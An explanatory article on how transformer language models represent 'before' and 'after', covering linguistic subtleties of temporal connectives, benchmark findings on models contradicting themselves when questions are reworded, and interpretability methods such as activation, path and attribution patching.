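# How transformer language models represent before and after, and whether the mechanism survives paraphrase

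## What must a language model work out to say which event came first?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and scores every fragment of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These are usually transformers, which are stacks of similar layers whose numerical settings come from training on huge amounts of text. Any grasp a model has of "before" and "after" comes from this training, not from a programmer, and is stored somewhere among its millions or billions of settings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, want to know which parts handle the two words and whether the model still uses the same parts when someone rewords the sentence.

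Any adult who hears that a parade took place after a concert can say that the concert came first. There are several ways to reach that answer, and some of them don't use the word "after".

### One sentence through a transformer

A model that follows the text "The parade took place after the concert. The event that came first was the" should continue it with "concert", not "parade".

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this first vector to a dictionary definition without context. At this stage, "concert" has the same vector in every sentence, except that many models add information about its position.

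That vector is the start of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running vector at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Information passes between the parts of the model only through these vectors, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

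Each layer has two kinds of part, and the first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. In symbols, it adds W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j to the stream at position i. Here x_j is the vector at position j, A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. At the final "the" of the example, a head might put nearly all its weight on "concert" and copy that word to the current position. Copying the word is easier than getting the weight onto "concert" rather than "parade". If the model really uses the sentence, that weighting has to depend on "after" and on where the two nouns stand relative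 to it.

Next, a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It can combine information that the attention heads have already copied to that position, but it cannot retrieve more from elsewhere in the text.

After the last layer, the unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts to probabilities. Interpretability researchers mostly work with the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The right name scored higher than the wrong one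 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference was 3.56 on average. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Attention heads can only carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The parade took place after the concert", "parade" comes before "after", so the vector at "parade" cannot include any information from "after". In "After the concert, the parade took place", both nouns follow the connective (the word or phrase that states how two events are ordered), so both of their vectors can include information from it. The two sentences describe the same order of events, but the information about that order cannot be in quite the same places.

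### Mention order and chronological order

Two events in a text have a mention order, which is the order in which the text names them, and a chronological order, which is the order in which they happened. In English, the two orders can match or differ with either "before" or "after", because the clause that the word introduces (the subordinate clause) can come first or second. The four sentences below follow an example in *Young Children's Comprehension of Temporal Relations in Complex Sentences* (Blything, Davies and Cain, 2015), and in all of them the hat goes on first.

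| Connective | Subordinate clause | Sentence | Events named in sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | second | She put on her hat before she put on her scarf. | yes |
| before | first | Before she put on her scarf, she put on her hat. | no |
| after | first | After she put on her hat, she put on her scarf. | yes |
| after | second | She put on her scarf after she put on her hat. | no |

Linguists call the two "yes" rows iconic because the sentence mentions the events in the order they happened. *Understanding Temporal Relations in Mandarin Chinese* describes the same scheme.

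A program can get all four sentences right by combining the word with the grammar. The earlier event is in the main clause when the word is "before" and in the subordinate clause when it is "after". No single feature of the sentences is enough. Always picking the first event named is right in only two rows, and so is always picking the main-clause event. Picking the first event named for "before" and the second for "after" is also right in only two, because that rule ignores where the subordinate clause stands.

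People also find the out-of-sequence rows harder to process. In *"Before" and "after"*, Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida (2017) recorded brain potentials from 20 English speakers as they read such sentences word by word. Earlier work had found a sustained negative shift for sentences that open with "before", but it was unclear whether the scrambled sequence or the word itself caused it. When the researchers moved the clause to the end of the sentence, "after" became the more negative of the two, which is consistent with the scrambled sequence being the cause.

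### Ways to put the same order in other words

A paraphrase, in the sense that matters here, changes the wording and leaves the stated order of events alone. Starting from "The concert took place before the parade", the main kinds are these:

- a synonym of the connective: "The concert took place prior to the parade";
- the converse, which swaps both the connective and the events: "The parade took place after the concert";
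- a fronted clause or phrase: "Before the parade, the concert took place";
- a verb in place of the connective: "The concert preceded the parade", or "The parade followed the concert";
- no temporal connective at all: "The concert ended and the parade set off".

Some of these paraphrases are more demanding than others. A synonym keeps the mention order, so a model that ignores connectives and relies on mention order will pass a test made only of synonyms. The converse and fronting each reverse the mention order. Combining them gives "After the concert, the parade took place". This changes the connective but keeps the original mention order, so it is a useful control.

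English also has more connectives that can express temporal order than one might expect. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), a test of what language models infer from connectives, includes 24 of them. Besides the obvious ones, the list has "once", "as soon as", "thereafter" and even "because", since a cause normally starts earlier than its effect.

A text can also convey the order of events, though less strictly, without a connective such as "before" or "after". *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job candidate who walks into an interview room and immediately notices the size of the panel; the walking comes before the noticing. Tense can also indicate order, as when a story mentions late on that somebody "had" already applied. Plain "and" is a weaker signal still. *Pragmatic competence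 of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) treats "and then" as an implicature of "and", meaning something that listeners infer and that a speaker can take back. Someone may say that Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers, then add that in fact she did it after the company bought them. If the first statement had used "before" instead of "and", the addition would contradict it. So a model that changes its answer when "and" replaces "before" has not necessarily made a mistake.

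### Why "before" and "after" are not mirror images

Rewording "A before B" as its converse, "B after A", is not always safe, even though it seems the safest rewording of all. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after*, discuss the sentence "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem", which is true although he never finished it. Its converse, "Mozart finished the Requiem after he died", is absurd. An "after" clause commits the speaker to the event in it, whereas a "before" clause may leave open whether the event happened ("I left the country before anything happened") or even rule it out, as in the Mozart example.

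Semanticists disagree about how to explain why "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" is true even though he never finished it. David Beaver and Cleo Condoravdi propose that "A before B" is true if A happens earlier than the earliest time at which B comes true in any reasonably probable alternative course of history, including some in which Mozart lives on and finishes the piece. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld object that these alternatives must split from real history some time before his death, because a moment before it he was already dying, and nobody has a principled rule for how far back to go. If they split too early, he might finish the Requiem before the time of his actual death, which would make the sentence false. In *Before and After without Coercion*, Krifka does without the alternatives. He proposes that "A before B" means that A is the case when B has not been the case,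 and that listeners merely infer that B came later. On either view, "Which came first, his death or the finished Requiem?" is a bad test question because only one of the two happened.

Events that last add another difficulty, because "after" can allow two events to overlap while "before" does not. Rett (2020), in *Eliminating EARLIEST*, contrasts "John met Mary before she was president" with "John met Mary after she was president". The first is false if they met halfway through her term. The second can be true whether they met during her term or after it. Rett's informal survey found that "before" and "after" differ in all 17 languages in whether they imply that the event they introduce happened, but the readings for lasting events varied. German speakers, for instance, took the "after" sentence to mean that Mary was no longer president.

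Events that last for some time can be related in more ways than earlier and later. Allen's interval algebra, a standard scheme, has thirteen relations, including "overlaps", "during" and "meets" (one event ends just as the other begins). Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) used it to label 360 short narratives in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and about a fifth of the event pairs they scored were neither plain "before" nor plain "after". Brubaker and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which event *started* first, and Johnson and colleagues also had their annotators compare starting points. Brief events that both took place are the safest material for a converse test.

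### Five sources of a right answer

A model that names the right event may have used the connective, or it may have relied on the order in which the events are mentioned. Mention order works surprisingly well in ordinary prose. In the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, 23.9% of the before/after pairs appear in reverse, so a reader who assumed that events happened in the order they were mentioned would get the other 76% right.

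Position in the context is a third source. It is where a passage or list item sits in the model's whole input, which can differ from the order in which a story tells its events. The two orders usually match. Sakhawat and colleagues gave each model a story and a list of its events, and the list and story agreed on the order of 93.3% of pairs. But for one of the five models, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, accuracy fell sharply whenever the list put the event that happened later first, regardless of the order in which the story told them.

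Dates and clock times are a fourth source of information about order. Someone who reads that one treaty dates from 1648 and another from 1815 can order them by comparing the numbers, without a connective.

The fifth is memory of how such things usually go. People cook before they eat and put on socks before boots. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, measure this kind of expectation with a simple ratio. For cooking and eating it would be

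b(cook, eat, before) = c(cook, eat, before) / [c(cook, eat, before) + c(cook, eat, after)],

where c counts how often the pair occurs in a body of text in that relation. If cooking comes first in 90 cases out of 100, the score is 0.9. The interesting examples are those where the text goes against the habit. People mostly fall ill and then see a doctor, but in "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick" the visit comes first. Fang and colleagues also count verb tense and sentence structure as clues, so the five sources do not exhaust the possibilities.

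Young children can sometimes work out which event came first without understanding "before" or "after". Blything and colleagues tested 91 children aged three to seven, and the youngest did better when a sentence mentioned events in the order they happened. Earlier studies had found that children aged three to five also rely on familiar routines. A child who knows that socks go on before boots can understand "She put on her boots, after she put on her socks" without knowing what "after" means. This doesn't work for hats and scarves, because they have no usual order.

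A prompt might contain two diary entries, "6 pm: Rosa cooked the stew before she ate it" and "7 pm: Rosa ate the stew," followed by the question "Which did Rosa do first?" Five cues indicate that cooking came first: the word "before," the order in which the first entry mentions the events, the order of the entries, the clock times, and the common knowledge that people cook stew before eating it. A model that answers "cooked" may have used all five cues or any one of them, so the answer alone doesn't show which it used.

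The remedy is to change one thing at a time while keeping the true answer the same. An experimenter can swap the two entries, delete the times, or write "Rosa ate the stew after she cooked it" to reverse the order of mention. Researchers use the same principle to build prompt pairs for activation patching, which swaps a component's output between two prompts. Brubaker and colleagues invent the events so that a model can't rely on memory. Their sentence "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" has no dates or familiar routine, and the order of mention suggests the wrong answer, so only "once" shows that Wugfest came first. A model could still guess correctly between two names, so the test also needs the fronted version ("Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened") and both versions with the names exchanged.

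## How often do models contradict themselves when a question about order is reworded?

Many language models have given the same answer to two opposite questions about order when asked in separate prompts. For example, if a text states that a concert took place before a parade, the right answer to "Was the concert before the parade?" is yes and the right answer to "Was the concert after the parade?" is no, but a model may answer yes to both or no to both.

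Swapping the connective reverses the right answer, so the two questions are not paraphrases. Asking both is still the simplest way to check whether a model's answer depends on the connective at all, and if it doesn't, there is no mechanism for "before" and "after" to look for.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this check to measure inconsistency in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* They took yes/no questions about the order of events from an existing test and wrote a second version of each with "before" and "after" swapped, which gave 224 pairs. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both versions. A pair counts towards accuracy only if both answers are right. In the remaining pairs, both answers are wrong.

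A model that guessed at random would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, give the same answer to both questions in 50%, and get both wrong in 25%. A model that always answered "yes" would contradict itself on every pair, even though half its individual answers would be correct. The table gives some of the 2023 results, from prompts that each included a few worked examples. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

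| Model | Both right | Same answer twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.4% | 27.2% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 46.4% | 49.0% | 4.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 33.9% | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29.8% | 65.8% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.6% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% | 25% |

GPT-4, the best model of the time, still gave the same answer to both questions in about 27% of pairs (31% without the worked examples). Random guessing would not produce rates far above 50%, so LLaMA-13B's rate implies that swapping "before" for "after" made almost no difference to its answer. In every model, very few pairs had both answers reversed, so the failures mostly did not come from consistently mistaking "before" for "after".

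Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the inconsistency rate in every case, though only slightly for GPT-4. For three of the LLaMA models, accuracy also fell. Since the three shares add up to 100%, some pairs must have gone from half right to entirely wrong, so a lower inconsistency rate does not always mean better answers.

The swap is also a fair test only for events that happen at different times, because "no" is the right answer to both questions if the events happen at the same time.

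### A preference for one word

The inconsistency rate doesn't measure which answer a model repeats. Kishore and He (2024) recorded this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data* and found that the two models favored opposite answers.

In the first of two formats, the model read a text and judged whether a statement such as "Trisha got a job at a diner before she closed it" was true, then judged the same statement with "after" in place of "before". For events that the text mentions outright, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself by giving both statements the same verdict in 94.6% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 32.4%. For events that a reader has to infer, the figures were 83.3% and 67.1%. In the contradictory pairs, GPT-3.5 favoured "true" and GPT-4 favoured "false", with shares of 75% and 92% respectively for inferred events.

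The second format removed the true/false choice and had the model name the relation itself. "Before" was the correct answer for 58% of the explicit events, but GPT-4 chose it 67% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 48%. So GPT-4 seemed to favor "before" and GPT-3.5 "after", though the evidence for this bias is weaker than for the true/false one. On inferred events, GPT-4 chose "before" about as often as it was correct (58.5% against 57.8%). The paper also gives two different counts of how often each answer was correct for the explicit events, and if the other count is right, GPT-3.5 had no overall preference for "after" on them.

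In older models, the preference for "before" or "after" depended on the word's position in the sentence. Pandia and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. In "___ the campaign finance laws changed, Albert ran for mayor", both words make sense, but "after" puts the events in chronological order. When the blank is in the middle ("Albert ran for mayor ___ the campaign finance laws changed"), "before" puts them in chronological order. The models preferred "after" at the start in 68% to 95% of sentences, but preferred "before" in the middle in only 24% to 56%. A general preference for chronological order should have appeared in both positions, so a tendency to start sentences with "after" fits the results better. No model made both chronological choices in more than 41% of pairs, where chance is 25%.

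Another of their tests, which had right answers, extended the sentence about Maggie's paperwork and the new computers, in which "and" suggests "and then". After "which is to say", the right answer was "before", which restates the suggested order. After "in fact", it was "after", which corrects it. One version of ALBERT was right on 98% of the restatements and 6% of the corrections, because it wrote "before" nearly every time. No model got both the restatement and the correction right in more than 20% of pairs.

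### Knowing the dates without knowing the order

A model could also order well-known events by comparing memorised dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Walat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 gave the right year for 53% to 75% of events, but they ordered events correctly only about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

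Suppose a model knows each date with probability 0.75, independently, compares the dates when it knows both, and guesses otherwise. It should be right in about 78% of cases (0.75² + (1 − 0.75²)/2). If it knows each date with probability 0.53, it should be right in about 64%. These estimates are low, because an approximate date is enough when the events are far apart. GPT-4 did improve as the gap between events grew, reaching 86.6% for events a hundred years apart. For the other three models, knowing both dates evidently did not lead to knowing which event came first.

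*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) puts the dates in the prompt so that models don't have to recall them. A typical item gives the fourth cholera pandemic as 1863 to 1875 and the Second World War as 1939 to 1945, and asks whether it is true that the first was "before" the second. Similar items cover the other interval relations in Allen's scheme, and the models did much better on some relations than others.

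### Making the model consider the opposite question

If a model contradicts itself across two prompts, one remedy is to put both questions in the same prompt. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) does this in three steps. The model first writes the opposite question, for example by changing "after" to "before", and then answers it. The last prompt contains the original question, the opposite question and the model's answer to it, and the model considers them together before giving a final answer.

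On the question pairs of Qiu and colleagues, this cut the inconsistency of GPT-4o from 20.1% to 8.0% and that of Llama-3-8B from 57.6% to 32.7%. Accuracy on individual questions went up too, from 86.4% to 93.8% for GPT-4o, so the models were not just becoming consistently wrong. The last step matters. Taking the answer to the opposite question and simply flipping it worked less well, presumably because the model is about as likely to get that question wrong as the original. (Kim and Hwang describe a pair as inconsistent if at least one answer is wrong, which would include fully reversed pairs. Their figures are best compared with each other, not with those from 2023.)

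The method helped little or not at all when the task was to compare dates and times: on one such test, Llama-3-8B scored 68.0% without it, 67.3% with it, and 74.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Using several opposite questions worked worse than using one. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini had to write the opposite question and answer everything in a single step, its inconsistency was 27.7%, compared with 19.6% for the full procedure.

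These gains may not extend to single questions, because the prompt supplies the constraint that both statements can't be true. *Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still reports inconsistent answers when "before" becomes "after" in a question, and traces the models' answers to a small set of attention heads.

### Stories told out of sequence

All these tests change the question and keep the text fixed. Models can also be tested on text that names events out of order.

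How often models contradict themselves depends on the kind of text. Qiu and colleagues examined articles in which only 56% of 3,333 event pairs appeared in chronological order, far fewer than in the stories of Sakhawat and colleagues. In such articles, the order in which events are mentioned is a weak clue to the order in which they happened. They also rewrote 100 short stories, once in sequence and once inverted, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two versions. The models slightly preferred the version in sequence, but this preference nearly disappeared in a second set of texts that kept words like "before" and "after". Accuracy also varies by genre. *LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a test built from complaints filed in US federal courts, found models up to 10.5% more accurate on these complaints than on narratives, although models still had difficulty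 with nested clauses.

The most detailed evidence comes from the October 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues. They wrote 360 stories, which typically have 241 words and 17 events, and almost none gives a calendar date. Given a story and a numbered list of its events, the model fills in a grid with one row and one column per event. The cell in row 3, column 7 holds the relation of event 3 to event 7, chosen from Allen's thirteen temporal relations. The cell in row 7, column 3 holds the relation of event 7 to event 3, so if the first cell is "before", the second must be "after". The researchers fixed the prompt, the scoring and seven hypotheses before they ran any model. They tested five inexpensive models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo produced almost no usable output, so the discussion below omits it.

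The mirrored cells provide a second measure of self-contradiction. They swap the events but keep the connective the same, so the two cells should contain converse relations. DeepSeek broke this rule in 0.3% of the pairs for which it filled in both cells, GPT-6-Luna in 6.4%, Gemini in 21.3% and Qwen in 37.6%. This test is easier than one with two separate prompts, because the model writes both cells in one output and can work out the second from the first. Passing it also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since DeepSeek was still wrong in 24.7% of the cells it filled in.

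Before/after pairs that the story tells in reverse were harder for all four models:

| Model | Told in sequence | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.543 | 0.415 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.436 | 0.282 |
| Gemini | 0.450 | 0.214 |
| Qwen | 0.257 | 0.175 |

These accuracies are low mostly because of formatting errors. The models often wrote a row with one symbol too many or too few, and the scoring program then discarded the whole row and counted every cell in it as an error. Lost rows only partly explain the gap between the columns. When the models answered a reversed pair incorrectly, excluding lost cells, their answer matched the order in which the events appeared in the text about three quarters of the time for DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, and 47% of the time for Qwen.

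The order in which a story mentions events usually matches their order in the numbered list, so either could influence a model's answer. Sakhawat and colleagues separated the two by sorting the answered before/after pairs into four groups, according to whether the story and the list each gave the events in chronological order. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.909 when both did, 0.923 and 0.916 when only one was reversed, and 0.739 when both were. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to 0.711 when both were reversed. So for these two models, a flashback did little harm as long as the list gave the events in the right order.

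### Why the first regression found nothing

Sakhawat and colleagues first tested the effect of reversal with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors change the odds of a right answer. They found no significant effect for any of the four models, but they explain that this result came from a flaw in the set-up.

The regression used three factors: whether the story told the pair in reverse, how many sentences lay between the two events, and which relation was the right answer. For every scored before/after pair, the first and third factors are equivalent, so controlling for the right answer also removed the effect of reversal. They are equivalent because the study scores only one cell per pair, the one that relates the lower-numbered event to the higher-numbered one. If a job interview is event 3 and the application is event 7, the right relation of 3 to 7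 is "after" because the list names the later event first. The right answer would otherwise be a sensible control, since "after" might be harder than "before".

The remaining comparison was between pairs that have the same right answer but appear in different orders in the story. One side of each comparison consists of pairs on which the story and the list disagree, and only about 4,000 of the 47,000 pairs DeepSeek answered are of this kind. The regression also assumed that telling a pair in reverse has one fixed effect, but for DeepSeek the effect is almost zero when the list is in sequence and large when the list is reversed too.

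The researchers then fitted a regression with a separate term for the two reversals occurring together. For DeepSeek, this term's odds ratio was 0.222 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.507), which can be roughly reproduced from the four accuracies. Accuracy was 0.909 with neither reversal, which means odds of 10 to 1 for a right answer. With one reversal it was 0.923 or 0.916, which means odds of about 12 to 1 or 10.9 to 1. If the two reversals worked independently, the odds with both would be 12 × 10.9 / 10, or about 13 to 1. The actual accuracy with both was 0.739, which means odds of about 2.8 to 1, roughly a fifth of that. Gemini (0.096) and Qwen (0.200) also showed a significant effect. GPT-6-Luna's odds ratio of 0.473 was also below 1, but its interval (0.152 to 1.473) included 1, which would mean no effect.

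The overlap between list order and the right answer causes a further problem, which the second regression does not remove. Sakhawat and colleagues take Gemini's drop to 0.375 and 0.232 in the two groups with a reversed list as a sign that it relies on list position. But the right answer in both groups is always "after", so a model biased toward answering "before" would show the same drop. The mirrored cells could help distinguish the two explanations, because the right answer for a reversed list in those cells is "before".

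### One wrong answer, several causes

The same difficulty affects yes/no questions. Suppose a text says "The parade took place after the concert." The correct answer to "Was the parade before the concert?" is no, and the correct answer to "Was the parade after the concert?" is yes. Some faulty ways of answering would give the following results.

| What the model does | "Before" question | "After" question |
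|---|---|---|
| Misreads "after" in the text as "before" | yes | no |
| Assumes that the first event mentioned came first | yes | no |
| Ignores the connective in the question and checks only that both events occur | yes | yes |
| Answers "yes" to everything | yes | yes |

All four give the same wrong answer to the first question. The upper two and the lower two answer the second question differently, and only the lower two count as inconsistent under Qiu and colleagues' measure. A model that relied entirely on mention order would look perfectly consistent.

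Further rewording can help tell these faults apart, but only up to a point. If the text becomes "The concert took place before the parade", the model that relies on mention order gets both questions right, while one that confuses the two connectives still gets them wrong. Asking "Which came first?" removes any bias towards "yes" but may introduce a bias towards one position or one word, as happened when Kishore and He changed their format. Real models probably also mix these faults, and may rely on the connective in short sentences and on mention order in long stories. Two models that both contradict themselves on 27% of pairs could do so for different reasons, and their answers alone may not reveal the difference.

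## How does activation patching find the parts of a model that carry before and after?

A model's answers often fit several explanations, so researchers also intervene inside the model. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation (the vector it produces) from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If the prompts differ only in "before" versus "after" and copying a component's activation changes the answer, that activation must contain information that depends on that word.

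### Three runs

The two prompts could be these:

- clean: "The concert took place before the parade. The event that came first was the", which calls for "concert";
- corrupted: "The concert took place after the parade. The event that came first was the", which calls for "parade".

"Corrupted" is only the customary name. The second prompt is a perfectly good sentence with its own right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

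1. In the clean run, the model reads the clean prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. Everything later in the model then responds to the altered input as usual.

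The measure in all three runs is the logit of "concert" minus the logit of "parade". Suppose it is +2.0 in the clean run, −1.6 in the corrupted run and +0.2 in the patched run (invented numbers). The normalised effect of the component is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.2 + 1.6) / (2.0 + 1.6) = 1.8 / 3.6 = 0.5.

Patching this component closes half the gap between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the answer further towards "parade". The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1, because components feed into each other and have partly overlapping functions.

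The researcher repeats the third run for every component, and often for every position in the text. Some results are known in advance. The two prompts are identical up to the connective and attention only carries information forward, so patching anything at "concert" has no effect. Patching the residual stream at the connective before the first layer has an effect of exactly 1, because it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. So does patching the stream at the final position after the last layer. The patches in between show at which layers the information leaves the connective and where it goes.

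Patching can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap reveals components that process which person is named, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country. Similarly, swapping "before" for "after" will miss a head that detects that the answer should be an event, even if the model's output depends heavily on that head.

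### Choices in the set-up

An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a word's embedding instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the task of Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives the drink. The model's *name mover heads* attend to a name from the final position and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, they gave the right name 58% of their attention. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the two names exchanged, but after noise they gave one name 26% and the other 21%. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state unlike anything in its training, and they recommend swaps wherever possible. "Before" and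 "after" are easy to swap if each is a single token, but swapping in "prior to" changes the length of the prompt, so the positions no longer line up.

Results also depend on the measure. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a known harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, which was too little to stand out. Probability also exaggerates changes when the model is close to switching answers. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference avoids both problems, and a component that boosts "concert" and "parade" equally does not change it.

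The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply breaks the model tends to pull the two logits together. In the example above, that would move the difference from −1.6 to 0, an effect of 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44, which is nearly as high as the genuine component's. Checking the two logits separately can expose this.

The three runs above copy clean activations into the corrupted prompt, which is called denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean prompt. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the answer requires both components A and B, noising is better at finding them, because corrupting either one breaks the answer, while restoring only one leaves the other corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising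 is better, because restoring either one recovers the answer, while corrupting only one leaves the other working.

How much this matters depends on how similar the prompts are. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads by both methods. On the drink task in GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but at 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. This is a good reason to make small changes, such as replacing a single connective, at least at first.

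The last choice is how much to patch at once. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at whole layers, then moving to single heads. The effect of a large patch is not just the sum of the effects of smaller ones. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a result shows that the group matters without showing that any one layer in it does.

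### Patching a single path

Suppose patching head A changes the answer. A might write "concert" directly into the output, or it might only affect which tokens a later head, B, attends to. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, because everything after A responds to the change.

Path patching, introduced by Wang and colleagues, separates the two. It changes A's output only for one chosen receiver. The researcher stores the activations for both prompts, then runs the original prompt with A's output replaced by its value from the other prompt and every other head between A and the receiver held at its original value. This gives the input the receiver would get if A alone had changed. A further run uses that input for the receiver and lets everything after it run normally. If the receiver is the final output, the result is A's direct effect on the answer.

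Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They found three heads, called name movers, that directly raise the score of the correct name, and two that directly lower it. They then found four earlier heads that influence what the name movers attend to, and the heads whose output those four use. The same method could trace an answer that names an event back to the connective, and Yang and colleagues used it in their study of before/after questions.

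Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues turned the method into a test of whole explanations in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). The researcher lists every path that should matter, replaces the activations along all other paths with those from a different prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. They tested induction, in which a model continues a sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier in the text. In a small two-layer model, the standard account of induction explained 28.2% of the effect, and a version with extra paths explained 48.6%. An account of how a model handles "before" might likewise include the right heads but leave out half of what they do.

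### A faster estimate

Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. For each component, the estimate is

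estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient,

where the gradient tells how fast the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. The method assumes that the model keeps responding at the same rate all the way to the new activation.

The gradient-based estimates from *attribution patching* often don't match the effects of real patches. If a head already gives one word almost all its attention, a small change hardly matters and the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect on the answer nearly cancelled their effect through later parts, so that a small error in either made the estimate far too low. They corrected for both problems and advise using the estimates only to choose the top candidates for real patching. Attribution patching can also overestimate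 effects. In the experiments of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for connections between components were typically about twice as large as the true effects, and the two correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27).

Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the patched component. They add the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. The size of this term relative to the first estimate also works as a warning score. If the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

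Another remedy is to compute gradients at several points between the old and new activations. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used such a method to score every connection in a model, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They accepted some loss of accuracy because they had to find circuits at many stages of training.

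### Ablation and backup heads

Ablation is a cruder test than patching because it only removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts, which Wang and colleagues prefer because later parts of the model may rely on the output's usual level. If half the prompts say "before" and half say "after", the average removes the difference between them but keeps what they share. Ablating a head that carries the connective should reduce the model's accuracy to chance, whereas patching in the head's output from a prompt with the opposite connective should reverse the answer. A reversal is more specific evidence that the head carries the connective, since many kinds of damage can reduce accuracy to chance.

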